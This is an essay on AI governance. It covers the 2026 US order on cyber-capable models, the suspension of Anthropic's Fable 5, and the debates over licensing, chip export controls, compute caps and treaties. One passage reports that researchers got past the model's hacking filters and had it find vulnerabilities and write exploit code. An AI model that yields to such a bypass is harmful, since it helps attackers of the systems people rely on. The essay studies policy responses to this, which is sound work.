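In May, President Trump nearly signed an order that would have given the government up to 90 days to examine a model. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump rejected the draft because he thought it would hold back innovation. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) cites press reports that David Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, helped persuade Trump to reject it, then dropped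 his own opposition once the period was cut to 30 days.

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, concerns models with advanced cyber abilities. Under the Federal Register text, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the order covers, using a classified benchmark. A developer may ask for a ruling on an unfinished model. If the order covers the model, the developer and the government together choose the "trusted partners" that get early access after the government's review.

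A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organizations that defend computer systems. Fable 5 was for the public and had automated filters that blocked requests that might help with hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon then found a way past the filters. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

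On the evening of 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny access to all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The administration feared that hostile actors could use a jailbreak to turn the models to malicious ends, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that one official told Axios the government had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. The official added that the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its national security systems, perhaps within weeks. A short delay that gives defenders time to prepare is a reasonable aim, and even the Center for American Progress,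 a strong critic, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

The order was hard to answer, however, because the letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the company had received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and found that all could produce the same exploit demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in that result. But if the result is correct, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new and would have failed the test that Anderljung and colleagues proposed.

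The legal basis also looked weak. The Commerce Department relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who types a question into a model and reads the answer never receives the underlying technology, so it is doubtful that the company has exported anything. A legal technology company sued on 23 June.

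On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and agencies. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and both models returned the next day. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

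Before the Anthropic dispute was over, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners that the government approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. DW reports that officials were again worried about software vulnerabilities that foreign militaries or intelligence services could exploit. OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June, but said that such a process should not become the "long-term default". Altman accepted the need for safety testing but wrote, in a post that teiss quotes, "I just don’t like the idea of the government picking the customers." The government reportedly cleared a broad release on 8 July.

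Officials reportedly finished the framework that the June order called for in early August, but they declined to publish it.

### What the critics objected to

Critics disagree about how much power the government should have. The Center for American Progress, on the left, fears that a president could secretly favour allies, for example by giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. The free-market James Madison Institute thinks later administrations will use any regulatory chokepoint as a political weapon. It suggests developers could voluntarily share models with government testers a few weeks before release, which would need no new law.

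On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complains that nobody knows the requirements for getting a licence, including the officials who grant it. Transformer's newsletter is sympathetic to licensing but calls this the worst version of it, because the decision was arbitrary and came after the model was in use. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that by late June some people in the industry missed Biden-style regulation.

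The Brennan Center, which focuses on civil liberties, doubts that the agencies can do the work. The administration had cut a third of the staff at the main civilian cybersecurity agency, which helps set up the tests. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order never defines a trusted partner or limits how long partners can keep their privileged access. That could benefit large companies with friends in government. By contrast, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, considers the benchmark a good foundation and regrets that the order did not make review mandatory.

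Politics made the Anthropic decision especially hard to interpret. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow certain military and surveillance uses of its models, and a federal judge found the labelling unconstitutional. The administration's allies deny that the feud influenced the June order. The government published no reasons for the order, so outsiders can't tell whether it did.

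### Central authority or unchecked discretion

Most of the trouble came from discretion without published rules. The table compares what happened at each stage with what a licensing law could have required.

| Question | What the government did in 2026 | What a published rule could require |
|---|---|---|
| Who must apply? | The NSA used a classified benchmark | A public list of worrying abilities, with only the test questions kept secret |
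| At what stage? | It asked OpenAI before launch, but stopped Fable three days after launch | Review before launch, and stricter conditions for recalling a model |
| On what evidence? | It relied on a reported jailbreak and gave no written details | A comparison with what attackers can already do |
| Who decides? | White House offices, the NSA and the Commerce Department all had a part | One named official |
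| By when? | It announced no end date for either restriction | A short suspension that expires unless someone renews it |
| With what appeal? | The executive order created none | Written reasons and a fast hearing |

The FDA is as centralized as the Commerce Department, and its refusals also apply nationwide, but companies know broadly what evidence it requires and when it should decide. Critics who want fewer controls and critics who want a full licensing law agreed that the absence of rules was a problem. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

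Central authority made the consequences larger. One letter took a model away from users around the world, including those outside the United States, who had no say in the decision. Any authority that can stop a catastrophic release needs nearly that much reach, so the remedy is to limit when it can act and for how long. Published rules won't solve everything, since the NRC has many and is still slow, and a determined administration can bend published rules too.

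Officials will also sometimes need to act before a suitable rule exists. In June there was no agreed way to rate a jailbreak. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much ability they unlock, how many kinds of attack they work for, and how easy they are to use and to find. Until such a scale is ready, a law could allow a 14-day emergency suspension, with written reasons, that only a court could extend. A suspension that began on 12 June would have expired on 26 June unless the government persuaded a judge that Fable was more dangerous than the models already on the market.

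### Competing private overseers

Governments could license private regulators as well as developers. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call this a regulatory market. A government sets the result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It then licenses private regulators that show they can achieve it, and requires each developer to buy oversight from one of them. The regulators compete to find better and cheaper methods. The government checks their work and can withdraw their licences.

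A closely related proposal uses independent verification organizations. In the usual version, developers choose whether to seek verification, and those that pass get some protection in lawsuits. SB 813, a California bill along these lines, stalled in 2025. Companies have promised to hire auditors under the White House Accord, but these auditors are less independent than those in either proposal because no government licenses them.

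Private overseers could answer part of Hayek's objection. They could pay enough to attract experts, and they could change their methods without waiting for a new regulation. If they used different tests from one another, they would also be less likely to make the same errors.

Overseers might compete to be lenient, since a developer that can choose its overseer will prefer one that approves its models. Credit-rating agencies faced this incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks selling mortgage securities paid for the ratings. The official inquiry into the crisis found that Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. AI overseers would be under even more pressure, because they would have only five to ten possible customers and losing one could ruin them.

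An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported figures just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to change the system for a random group of factories. The regulator assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some measurements. This made auditors about 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory that broke the limit. The factories in this group also cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a false report.

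AI overseers could work under the same arrangement. They could no longer compete for customers, but they could compete for a larger share of the assignments by finding more dangers. Bova, Di Stefano and Han, who modelled regulatory markets mathematically, warn against paying overseers only when they catch unsafe behaviour, because developers would adjust to how hard the overseers were looking and there would be little reward for improving. They recommend paying overseers regularly and withholding the money if they miss something they should have caught.

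Measuring how well overseers perform is a harder problem. Anyone can count car crashes or sample the smoke from a chimney, but a good overseer and a careless one would have identical records until the first AI catastrophe. The government would have to test overseers by secretly giving them models with known dangerous abilities. An overseer that misses one dangerous model in five would catch all ten planted models only about 11 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁰), so even a small trial would usually expose it. The government could run such trials before letting any private overseer's verdict count towards a licence, and keep for itself the power to refuse a catastrophic release.

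## Controlling chips and data centres

A regulator can detect unlicensed training most easily through the hardware, because a frontier model needs tens of thousands of specialized chips that only a few companies can make. A new training method is harder to track because it can spread by email or in an engineer's head.

Carlsmith names two of those companies: ASML, which builds the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC, which uses those machines to make the chips. Fortune (2025) put Nvidia's share of the market for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips behind the AI boom, at over 80 per cent. Data centres are also hard to hide. In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025), Ken Glueck of the cloud company Oracle jokes that those that can train frontier models draw so much power that "you can see them from Mars".

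Officials can also count chips. The US government rates each chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip in 2024, has a TPP of about 15,800. Officials can add up the TPP of different kinds of chips and express the total as a number of H100s.

### From reporting to hard caps

Reporting rules are the least demanding for companies, which have to tell the government about large training runs or the chips they own but can then carry on. Under an export licence, the seller needs permission before the chips leave the country. But officials decide only once, and may not know where the chips go afterwards.

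Location checks are meant to fill this gap. In one method, a computer in a known place sends a signal to a chip and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, so a chip that answers within ten milliseconds must be less than about 1,500 kilometres away. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require location checks on exported AI chips. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the check could be a timed signal, an inspection or a statement from the company. The American chip industry's trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that Nvidia could meet them.

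Supporters at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund argue that location checks would allow more exports, because officials would no longer need broad restrictions to stop smuggling. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objects that the checks could give attackers a way into the chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill allows "periodic" audits without requiring surprise ones, so a smuggler could hide the evidence before the auditors came. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but any inspection announced in advance has this weakness.

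A House committee approved the bill in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, said the bill would go into the Senate's annual defence bill along with two other chip bills. Negotiators expect to publish the final text this month.

Limits built into the hardware are more intrusive, because they let an authority refuse a computation as well as observe it. In *Compute accounting technical details*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes combining them with caps of 10²⁷ FLOP for training a model and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running one. Companies would have to register training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. Any tightly connected cluster capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, or about 1,000 H100s, would need regular permission from a remote "governor". The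 cluster would send the governor data about its activity and requests to do more.

The training cap is close to the current frontier, since a fivefold yearly increase in training compute takes runs from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP in about 17 months.

Besides the usual training computation, Aguirre's accounting includes fine-tuning, data preparation and, for a distilled model, the training of the larger model it learned from. It excludes discarded trial models. This would close several gaps in ordinary compute thresholds, but auditors would have to reconstruct which earlier computations had influenced a model. Much of the information they would need is in engineers' notes and memories, or on a rival's servers.

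The plan does include ways to change course. An international agency could lower the cap as algorithms improved, or raise it if developers showed that larger models were safe. The United States would begin with its own pause, which it could lift if other countries refused to join.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

No government has tried anything as strict as Aguirre's caps. The closest chip policy has come to central planning is the AI Diffusion Rule, which the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) justifies the rule on the grounds that advanced models could help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks or mass surveillance. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* calls the rule "sweeping" and "interventionist", since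 officials would decide who could import advanced chips, how many, and where they could use them.

According to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), officials sorted countries into three groups. A few close allies could import chips with almost no restrictions. Countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, still could not import them. Every other country got a quota.

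Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs: Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) gives the quota as 790 million TPP per country for the period from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Switzerland and Saudi Arabia had the same quota. A country could double its quota by signing an agreement with the US government. The Diplomat (2025) pointed out that one data centre at Elon Musk's xAI already had twice as many chips as the basic quota allowed a whole country.

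A company in a middle-group country could buy the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. The largest American cloud providers could exceed the national quotas if they won trusted status. In return, they had to keep most of their AI computing power in the United States, with no more than 25 per cent in the middle group and no more than 7 per cent in any one of its countries.

The Carnegie Endowment supported the basic structure but thought several of the numbers were wrong. It expected India to reach its quota quickly. It thought the 7 per cent limit added little security, because the 25 per cent limit and strict security standards already applied. It also found the exception for small buyers too generous, since a smuggler could set up several shell companies and claim it for each one. Thirty such companies could have acquired a whole country's three-year quota of chips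 in one year. Carnegie suggested lowering the exception to about 300 chips and doubling it each year as chips improved.

Companies objected much more strongly. Nvidia called the rule a "regulatory morass" that officials had drafted in secret. Ten days before publication, Glueck complained that nobody had consulted the industry. The draft did not seem to settle whether replacing old chips would count towards a country's quota, or what would happen to banks that run cloud services in their own buildings. These are the kind of practical details that Scott thinks planners miss, and a few weeks of consultation would have revealed them.

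But the people with practical knowledge also had a product to sell. Glueck called fears about diversion "unfounded", saying that suppliers tightly controlled where GPUs went. Fourteen months later, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. A planner needs to listen to the industry and have a way to check its claims.

BIS had allowed for some feedback by letting companies comment until 15 May 2025, the day they were due to start complying. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS promised a replacement. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status.

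### Eighteen months without a replacement

The replacement took a year and a half, during which the old rule was not formally repealed and the government changed direction more than once. In January 2026 it began considering case by case whether to allow exports to China of Nvidia's H200, a more powerful successor to the H100. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, this implemented President Trump's plan to allow such sales to approved customers in return for 25 per cent of the revenue.

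Two months later officials were considering broader controls than Biden's. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) described a draft under which companies would need American permission for virtually all exports of AI chips to any country. Reuters' *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* adds that buyers of up to 100,000 chips would have needed assurances from their government. For 200,000 or more, officials considered demanding security guarantees or foreign investment in American data centres.

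The government withdrew the draft on 13 March, about a week after it became public, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). A former official told Karen Freifeld of Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreements inside the administration. Three days after the withdrawal, another part of the Commerce Department launched a programme to promote American AI exports. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai describe the programme as a separate, parallel initiative.

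BIS issued new controls in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), they formally abolish most of the Diffusion Rule and require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

The biggest change concerns renting computing power. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the loophole to a 2009 opinion, in which BIS decided that providing computing power over a network was not an export. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one in a third country. BIS (2026) says the new rule should stop companies from getting around shipment restrictions in this way.

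A seller now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country. That is about 760 H100s, which would take about a year to perform 10²⁵ FLOP at 40 per cent of their top speed, a realistic rate for a large training run. BIS adds together data centres that work as one system, but a customer could still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected ones. Splitting the work this way would be awkward for one large training run but good enough for running many copies of a finished model.

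### What the rule's short life can show

The Diffusion Rule's withdrawal is poor evidence that chip quotas fail. No company ever had to comply with the rule's quotas, so nobody learned whether 50,000 chips was too few, whether shell companies would have exploited the exception, or whether buyers would have turned to Chinese suppliers.

The politics of the BIS rule were very different from those of Scott's cases. Companies and foreign governments complained openly, an election changed who was in charge, and the new government dropped the plan before it took effect. The Tanzanian villagers Scott describes had no such protection. Scott recommends taking small steps that are easy to reverse. The rule was easy to reverse, but it was not small, because BIS wrote quotas for most of the world at once when it could have tried them in a few countries where it already suspected smuggling.

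The episode also suggests that officials can abandon a central plan without learning much from it. The Trump administration rejected the quotas as a burden, then was publicly associated for about a week with a draft that would have covered even close allies. For 18 months companies had to guess which parts of the old rule still reflected official policy. In November BIS repeated an earlier mistake when it put the new rule into force three days after publishing it and invited comments afterwards.

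The Carnegie Endowment had also warned that controls on particular countries would lead to "whack-a-mole". The United States restricted exports to the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, partly because of diversion to China, and smugglers then appeared in Southeast Asia. Carnegie predicted that further controls would push them towards India, other parts of Asia or Latin America. The November list, which includes four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil, fits that prediction fairly well. This was a real problem, and the worldwide quotas meant to solve it might have done so.

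### How quickly a follower could catch up

Even a perfect system for tracking chips would become less effective as training became more efficient. Carlsmith calculates how long a rogue developer would take to catch up with a leading developer that has paused. Suppose the rogue developer has a fraction *f* of the leader's compute, and the compute needed for a given capability halves every *h* months. The rogue developer would then catch up after *h* × log₂(1/*f*) months.

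If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, as estimated in 2024, a follower with 10 per cent of the leader's compute needs about 27 months (3.3 halvings) to reach the leader's current capability, and one with 1 per cent needs about 53 months (6.6 halvings). Epoch AI's newer guess of a tenfold fall each year would shorten these waits to about one and two years.

| Time for the needed compute to halve | Follower with 10% of the compute | Follower with 1% of the compute |
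|---|---|---|
| 14.3 months (slow end of the 2024 estimate) | 48 months | 95 months |
| 8 months | 27 months | 53 months |
| 4.5 months (fast end of the 2024 estimate) | 15 months | 30 months |
| 3.6 months (tenfold a year) | 12 months | 24 months |

The formula also measures the damage from smuggling. Each time the follower doubles its stock of chips, it needs one fewer halving to catch up. At the eight-month rate, a smuggling ring that raised a rogue developer from 10 to 20 per cent of the leader's compute would leave the regulator with eight months less time.

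These figures could be wrong in either direction. Researchers need a lot of compute to test new methods, so a pause that limited experiments would probably slow the improvement. AI systems that do research could speed it up. The calculation also assumes that the follower learns every new method, and that the methods work as well on a small cluster as on a large one. Some of the evidence on efficiency contradicts the second assumption.

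### Smuggling, renting and copying

Nobody knows how many chips have reached China illegally. The Super Micro charges are unproven, but they have helped persuade Congress that smuggling is a serious problem. In early December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate that he now believes people are smuggling computers containing the company's chips (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026).

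Renting chips may matter as much as smuggling them. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports suspicions that Megaspeed, a data centre company with an office in Singapore, sold Chinese companies remote access to American chips. A location check would not have helped, because the chips could have been where their paperwork said. In another case of a proxy replacing what matters, officials had been tracking where chips went instead of who used them. BIS took about four years to correct this after the first big controls on China in October 2022.

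Developers can avoid much of the need for chips by copying a rival's model through distillation. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) quotes an American official who considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters it was only one factor.

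Chip controls cannot prevent distillation, because it happens through ordinary access to the American models. A regulator would have to restrict customers or get developers to look for suspicious patterns of use. During a pause, distillation could help a follower reach the leader's level sooner, but it would help much less in going further, because the follower would have no stronger model to copy.

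The public can also download powerful models. Kapoor and Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute puts the gap between frontier capabilities and publicly available ones at a few months at most. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the chip controls have not kept China far from the frontier. The controls may still have slowed China, since nobody can observe how good its models would be if their developers had bought all the chips they wanted. The leading American companies also have stronger models that they have not released, so the real gap is longer than a comparison of public models suggests.

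### Whether one chokepoint makes a regime brittle

Kapoor and Narayanan think that relying on a single chokepoint makes nonproliferation brittle. They contrast AI with nuclear weapons, which require enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck that is very hard to get around. Advanced chips are also a physical bottleneck, and in some ways a tighter one, since so few companies can make them. The important difference is that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not.

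So far the chip controls have looked leaky rather than brittle. Smuggling, renting and distillation each weakened them gradually, which gave officials time to respond, though they did so slowly. A sudden failure would require a bigger change, such as a training method that worked on ordinary computers or Chinese factories that could match TSMC. Officials could do little about either in time, so a regime that relied only on chip controls could fairly be called brittle.

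Carlsmith replies that temporary control can still be worthwhile. He thinks a large coalition of countries could be reasonably confident, for at least a few years, that nobody would build AI capable of ending the world. Those may be the most valuable years, because safety researchers would solve the easiest problems first. He estimates that, if safe superintelligence could remove every other threat, each year of delay would leave people exposed to about a 0.75 per cent chance of dying and humanity to perhaps a 0.1 per cent chance of some other existential catastrophe. By this estimate, a pause would be worthwhile if it reduced the danger from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year.

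This is a good argument for a real pause, but it does not easily apply to American export policy. The chip controls slow Chinese developers while American ones keep racing, so the Americans may use the time gained to build more powerful models. Carlsmith's calculation also assumes a coordinated world in which leaders stop and restart development sensibly. He calls algorithmic progress one of his biggest uncertainties, and a potentially fatal problem for a pause that has to last decades.

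Whoever controls a single chokepoint will also be tempted to use it for other purposes. In 2026, American officials considered trading access to chips for a share of Nvidia's revenue and for investment in data centres. A country that has paid for its chips in this way will expect to receive them, whatever the regulator later learns about the risk.

### The surveillance that stricter control would need

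Carlsmith points out that the coalition could tighten its limits as algorithms improved. To reach Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, a developer would need about 79,000 H100s running for a year at 40 per cent of their top speed. Inspectors could find a site that size from its electricity use. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every eight months, the agency would have to lower the cap to about 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP after three years to keep the same capability out of reach. About 3,500 H100s could reach that in a year. If the compute needed fell tenfold a year, the cap would have to be 10²⁴ FLOP, which about 80 H100s in ten ordinary servers could reach in a year.

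At that point, counting large data centres would no longer be enough. Inspectors would need to know what universities, hospitals and small companies were doing with their computers, and the remote governor would have to collect data from all of them. This would be much harder to justify than inspecting a few dozen large data centres, and the authority could use the data for many purposes besides AI safety.

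Restricting research into better algorithms would mean that caps don't have to tighten as quickly, but it would require watching people even more closely. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about doing this within one country. Governments already ban some research on chemical and biological weapons, and most scientists obey laws that the state seriously enforces. He is much less hopeful about ruling out a secret programme in a rival country, which would take the surveillance he finds alarming.

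Lawmakers could limit this in advance by fixing the smallest cluster that inspectors may monitor. Aguirre's threshold for closer verification, about 1,000 H100s, is a reasonable candidate. At the eight-month rate, it would be a little over four years before a cluster just below that threshold could match today's 10²⁷ FLOP run with a year's work. At the tenfold rate, it would be less than two years.

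## Designing an international body

Limits on chips and training apply only where a government enforces them. If the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). If China paused too, the next country might take a couple of years. People who want strict control of AI therefore usually want an international body as well.

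### Central or fragmented

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) examine earlier treaties and organizations for lessons about such a body. They treat centralization as a matter of degree. For example, the World Trade Organization governs most of world trade, while hundreds of separate agreements cover the environment. They compare centralized and fragmented governance on six points.

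| Consideration | An example from history | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | Environmental negotiators avoided trade measures for fear of clashing with WTO rules | One body |
| Efficiency and participation | Poorer states struggle to attend, and report to, many overlapping bodies | One body |
| Slowness and brittleness | The Kyoto Protocol on climate took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force | Several bodies |
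| Breadth against depth | Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote | Several bodies |
| Forum shopping | Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property to bodies that suited them, while campaigners against landmines got a ban by starting a new forum | Either |
| Coordination | Separate trade agreements eventually came together in the WTO, but this took decades | Either |

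Negotiations also slow down as more countries join. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26 per cent cut in tariffs. The round of talks that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to reach a 38 per cent cut. AI talks could be slower still, because a few states and companies have most of the expertise and the most to lose.

A single body also gives lobbyists a single target, and a public failure could discredit better proposals for years. Cihon and colleagues argue that a fragmented system would collapse only if all its institutions failed at once. But that is more likely if they all rely on the same safety tests.

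They conclude that design matters more than centralization. A capable, adaptable body with a manageable remit would be better than a patchwork of separate ones, but a badly designed body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation", because governments would be stuck with it. This seems right, but it doesn't explain which features make a body adaptable. Three older attempts to control dangerous technologies offer some evidence on that.

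### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. A government committee, whose advisers included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspection alone could not stop other countries from building them, because inspectors who did no research would fall behind the people they were checking. The committee wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium mines, run the dangerous plants and lead the research, so that its staff would have the practical knowledge, which Scott calls metis, to recognize a threat.

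Bernard Baruch, the American negotiator, presented a tougher version to the United Nations that June. Under his plan, no state could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted governments to ban and destroy the weapons before they settled the details of control. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

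The Baruch Plan set a rigid order of concessions. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to an authority on which it expected to be outvoted, while the United States kept the bomb for an unspecified period. Smaller steps by both sides might have been easier to accept, but they might also have failed, since Stalin had already decided to build a bomb and the United States tested two more of its own during the talks.

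### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has a more modest role. It helps countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and checks that they don't divert material to weapons. Most states accepted inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970 and now has 191 parties.

For two decades, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency mainly checked the nuclear material that governments declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had visited regularly. The declared material had been in order, so checking it had not exposed the programme. The agency responded by taking environmental samples and making more use of intelligence from member states. In 1997 its board approved a model agreement,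 the Additional Protocol, that lets inspectors look for undeclared activity.

The agency learned from a serious failure, but it took six years to produce the new protocol, and each state could decide whether to sign. About 140 states now have a protocol in force. Iran stopped applying its protocol in 2021.

The treaty itself has been harder to change. It recognizes only states that tested a weapon before 1967 as nuclear powers, so India, Pakistan and Israel could join only by disarming. Scher and colleagues note that the parties have never amended it and have instead adapted it through conferences every five years. A member can leave with three months' notice. North Korea announced its departure in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, and the sanctions that followed did not stop its programme.

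The IAEA cannot punish anyone. It reports violations to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto. This weakness probably helped it survive, because no great power had to fear it the way the Soviet Union feared the authority Baruch proposed.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best example of a treaty whose parties learned and revised it quickly. It originally required countries to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the century. Within five years, the parties had agreed that rich countries would phase them out completely by 1996.

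They could move so fast because of an unusual adjustment procedure. Panels of experts, including people from the industries that used the chemicals, review the evidence at least every four years. The parties can then tighten the schedule for any chemical already on the treaty's list. They try to reach consensus, but a two-thirds majority is enough if it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the developed countries voting. The new schedule binds every party about six months later, including those that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it.

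Adding a new chemical to the list requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. This made one mistake slow to correct. Manufacturers replaced CFCs partly with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Cihon and colleagues point out that the ozone treaty encouraged the use of a chemical that climate negotiators were trying to limit, which they blame on the lack of any authority over both ozone and climate policy. In 2009, Micronesia and Mauritius proposed adding HFCs to the treaty. The parties agreed in Kigali in October 2016, and the cuts will take until the 2040s. The switch to HFCs still helped the climate overall, because CFCs warm it even more.

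In 2018 independent atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, although no country had declared making it. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities acted. Official reports alone would not have revealed the problem, just as they did not reveal Iraq's secret programme.

An AI treaty could copy the Montreal Protocol's distinction between adjustments and amendments. A qualified majority could change compute thresholds and tests quickly, while regulating a new kind of activity would need fresh consent from member countries. But the ozone negotiators had advantages that AI negotiators lack. Nobody saw refrigerants as a route to global dominance, companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, and a fund paid poorer countries to switch.

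### A treaty to halt superintelligence

Several groups have drafted AI treaties. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, drawing on the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher and colleagues at MIRI have since written a much more detailed agreement, intended to last, possibly for decades, until developers can build superintelligence safely.

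Their draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap, and requires approval for those above 10²². It also restricts research that would make AI more capable or violations harder to detect. They estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, so there would be fairly few people to watch. Inspectors could interview the researchers, and other countries would offer asylum to whistleblowers.

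Power would lie with an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China. Both would have to agree to any new policy, and either could veto a decision by the technical body that runs the system. Other countries could suggest amendments but not vote on them, so India or France would have to follow rules that only the United States and China had agreed to.

The draft avoids the dispute that helped defeat the Baruch Plan, because neither the United States nor China can be outvoted. But this also protects them from enforcement. A surprise inspection of a suspected site needs the consent of both council members, so either could block an inspection of its own data centres. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, such an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council votes within 12 hours to stop it. Scher and colleagues would also have the two countries monitor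 each other with their own intelligence services, which would help but would not replace access to the site.

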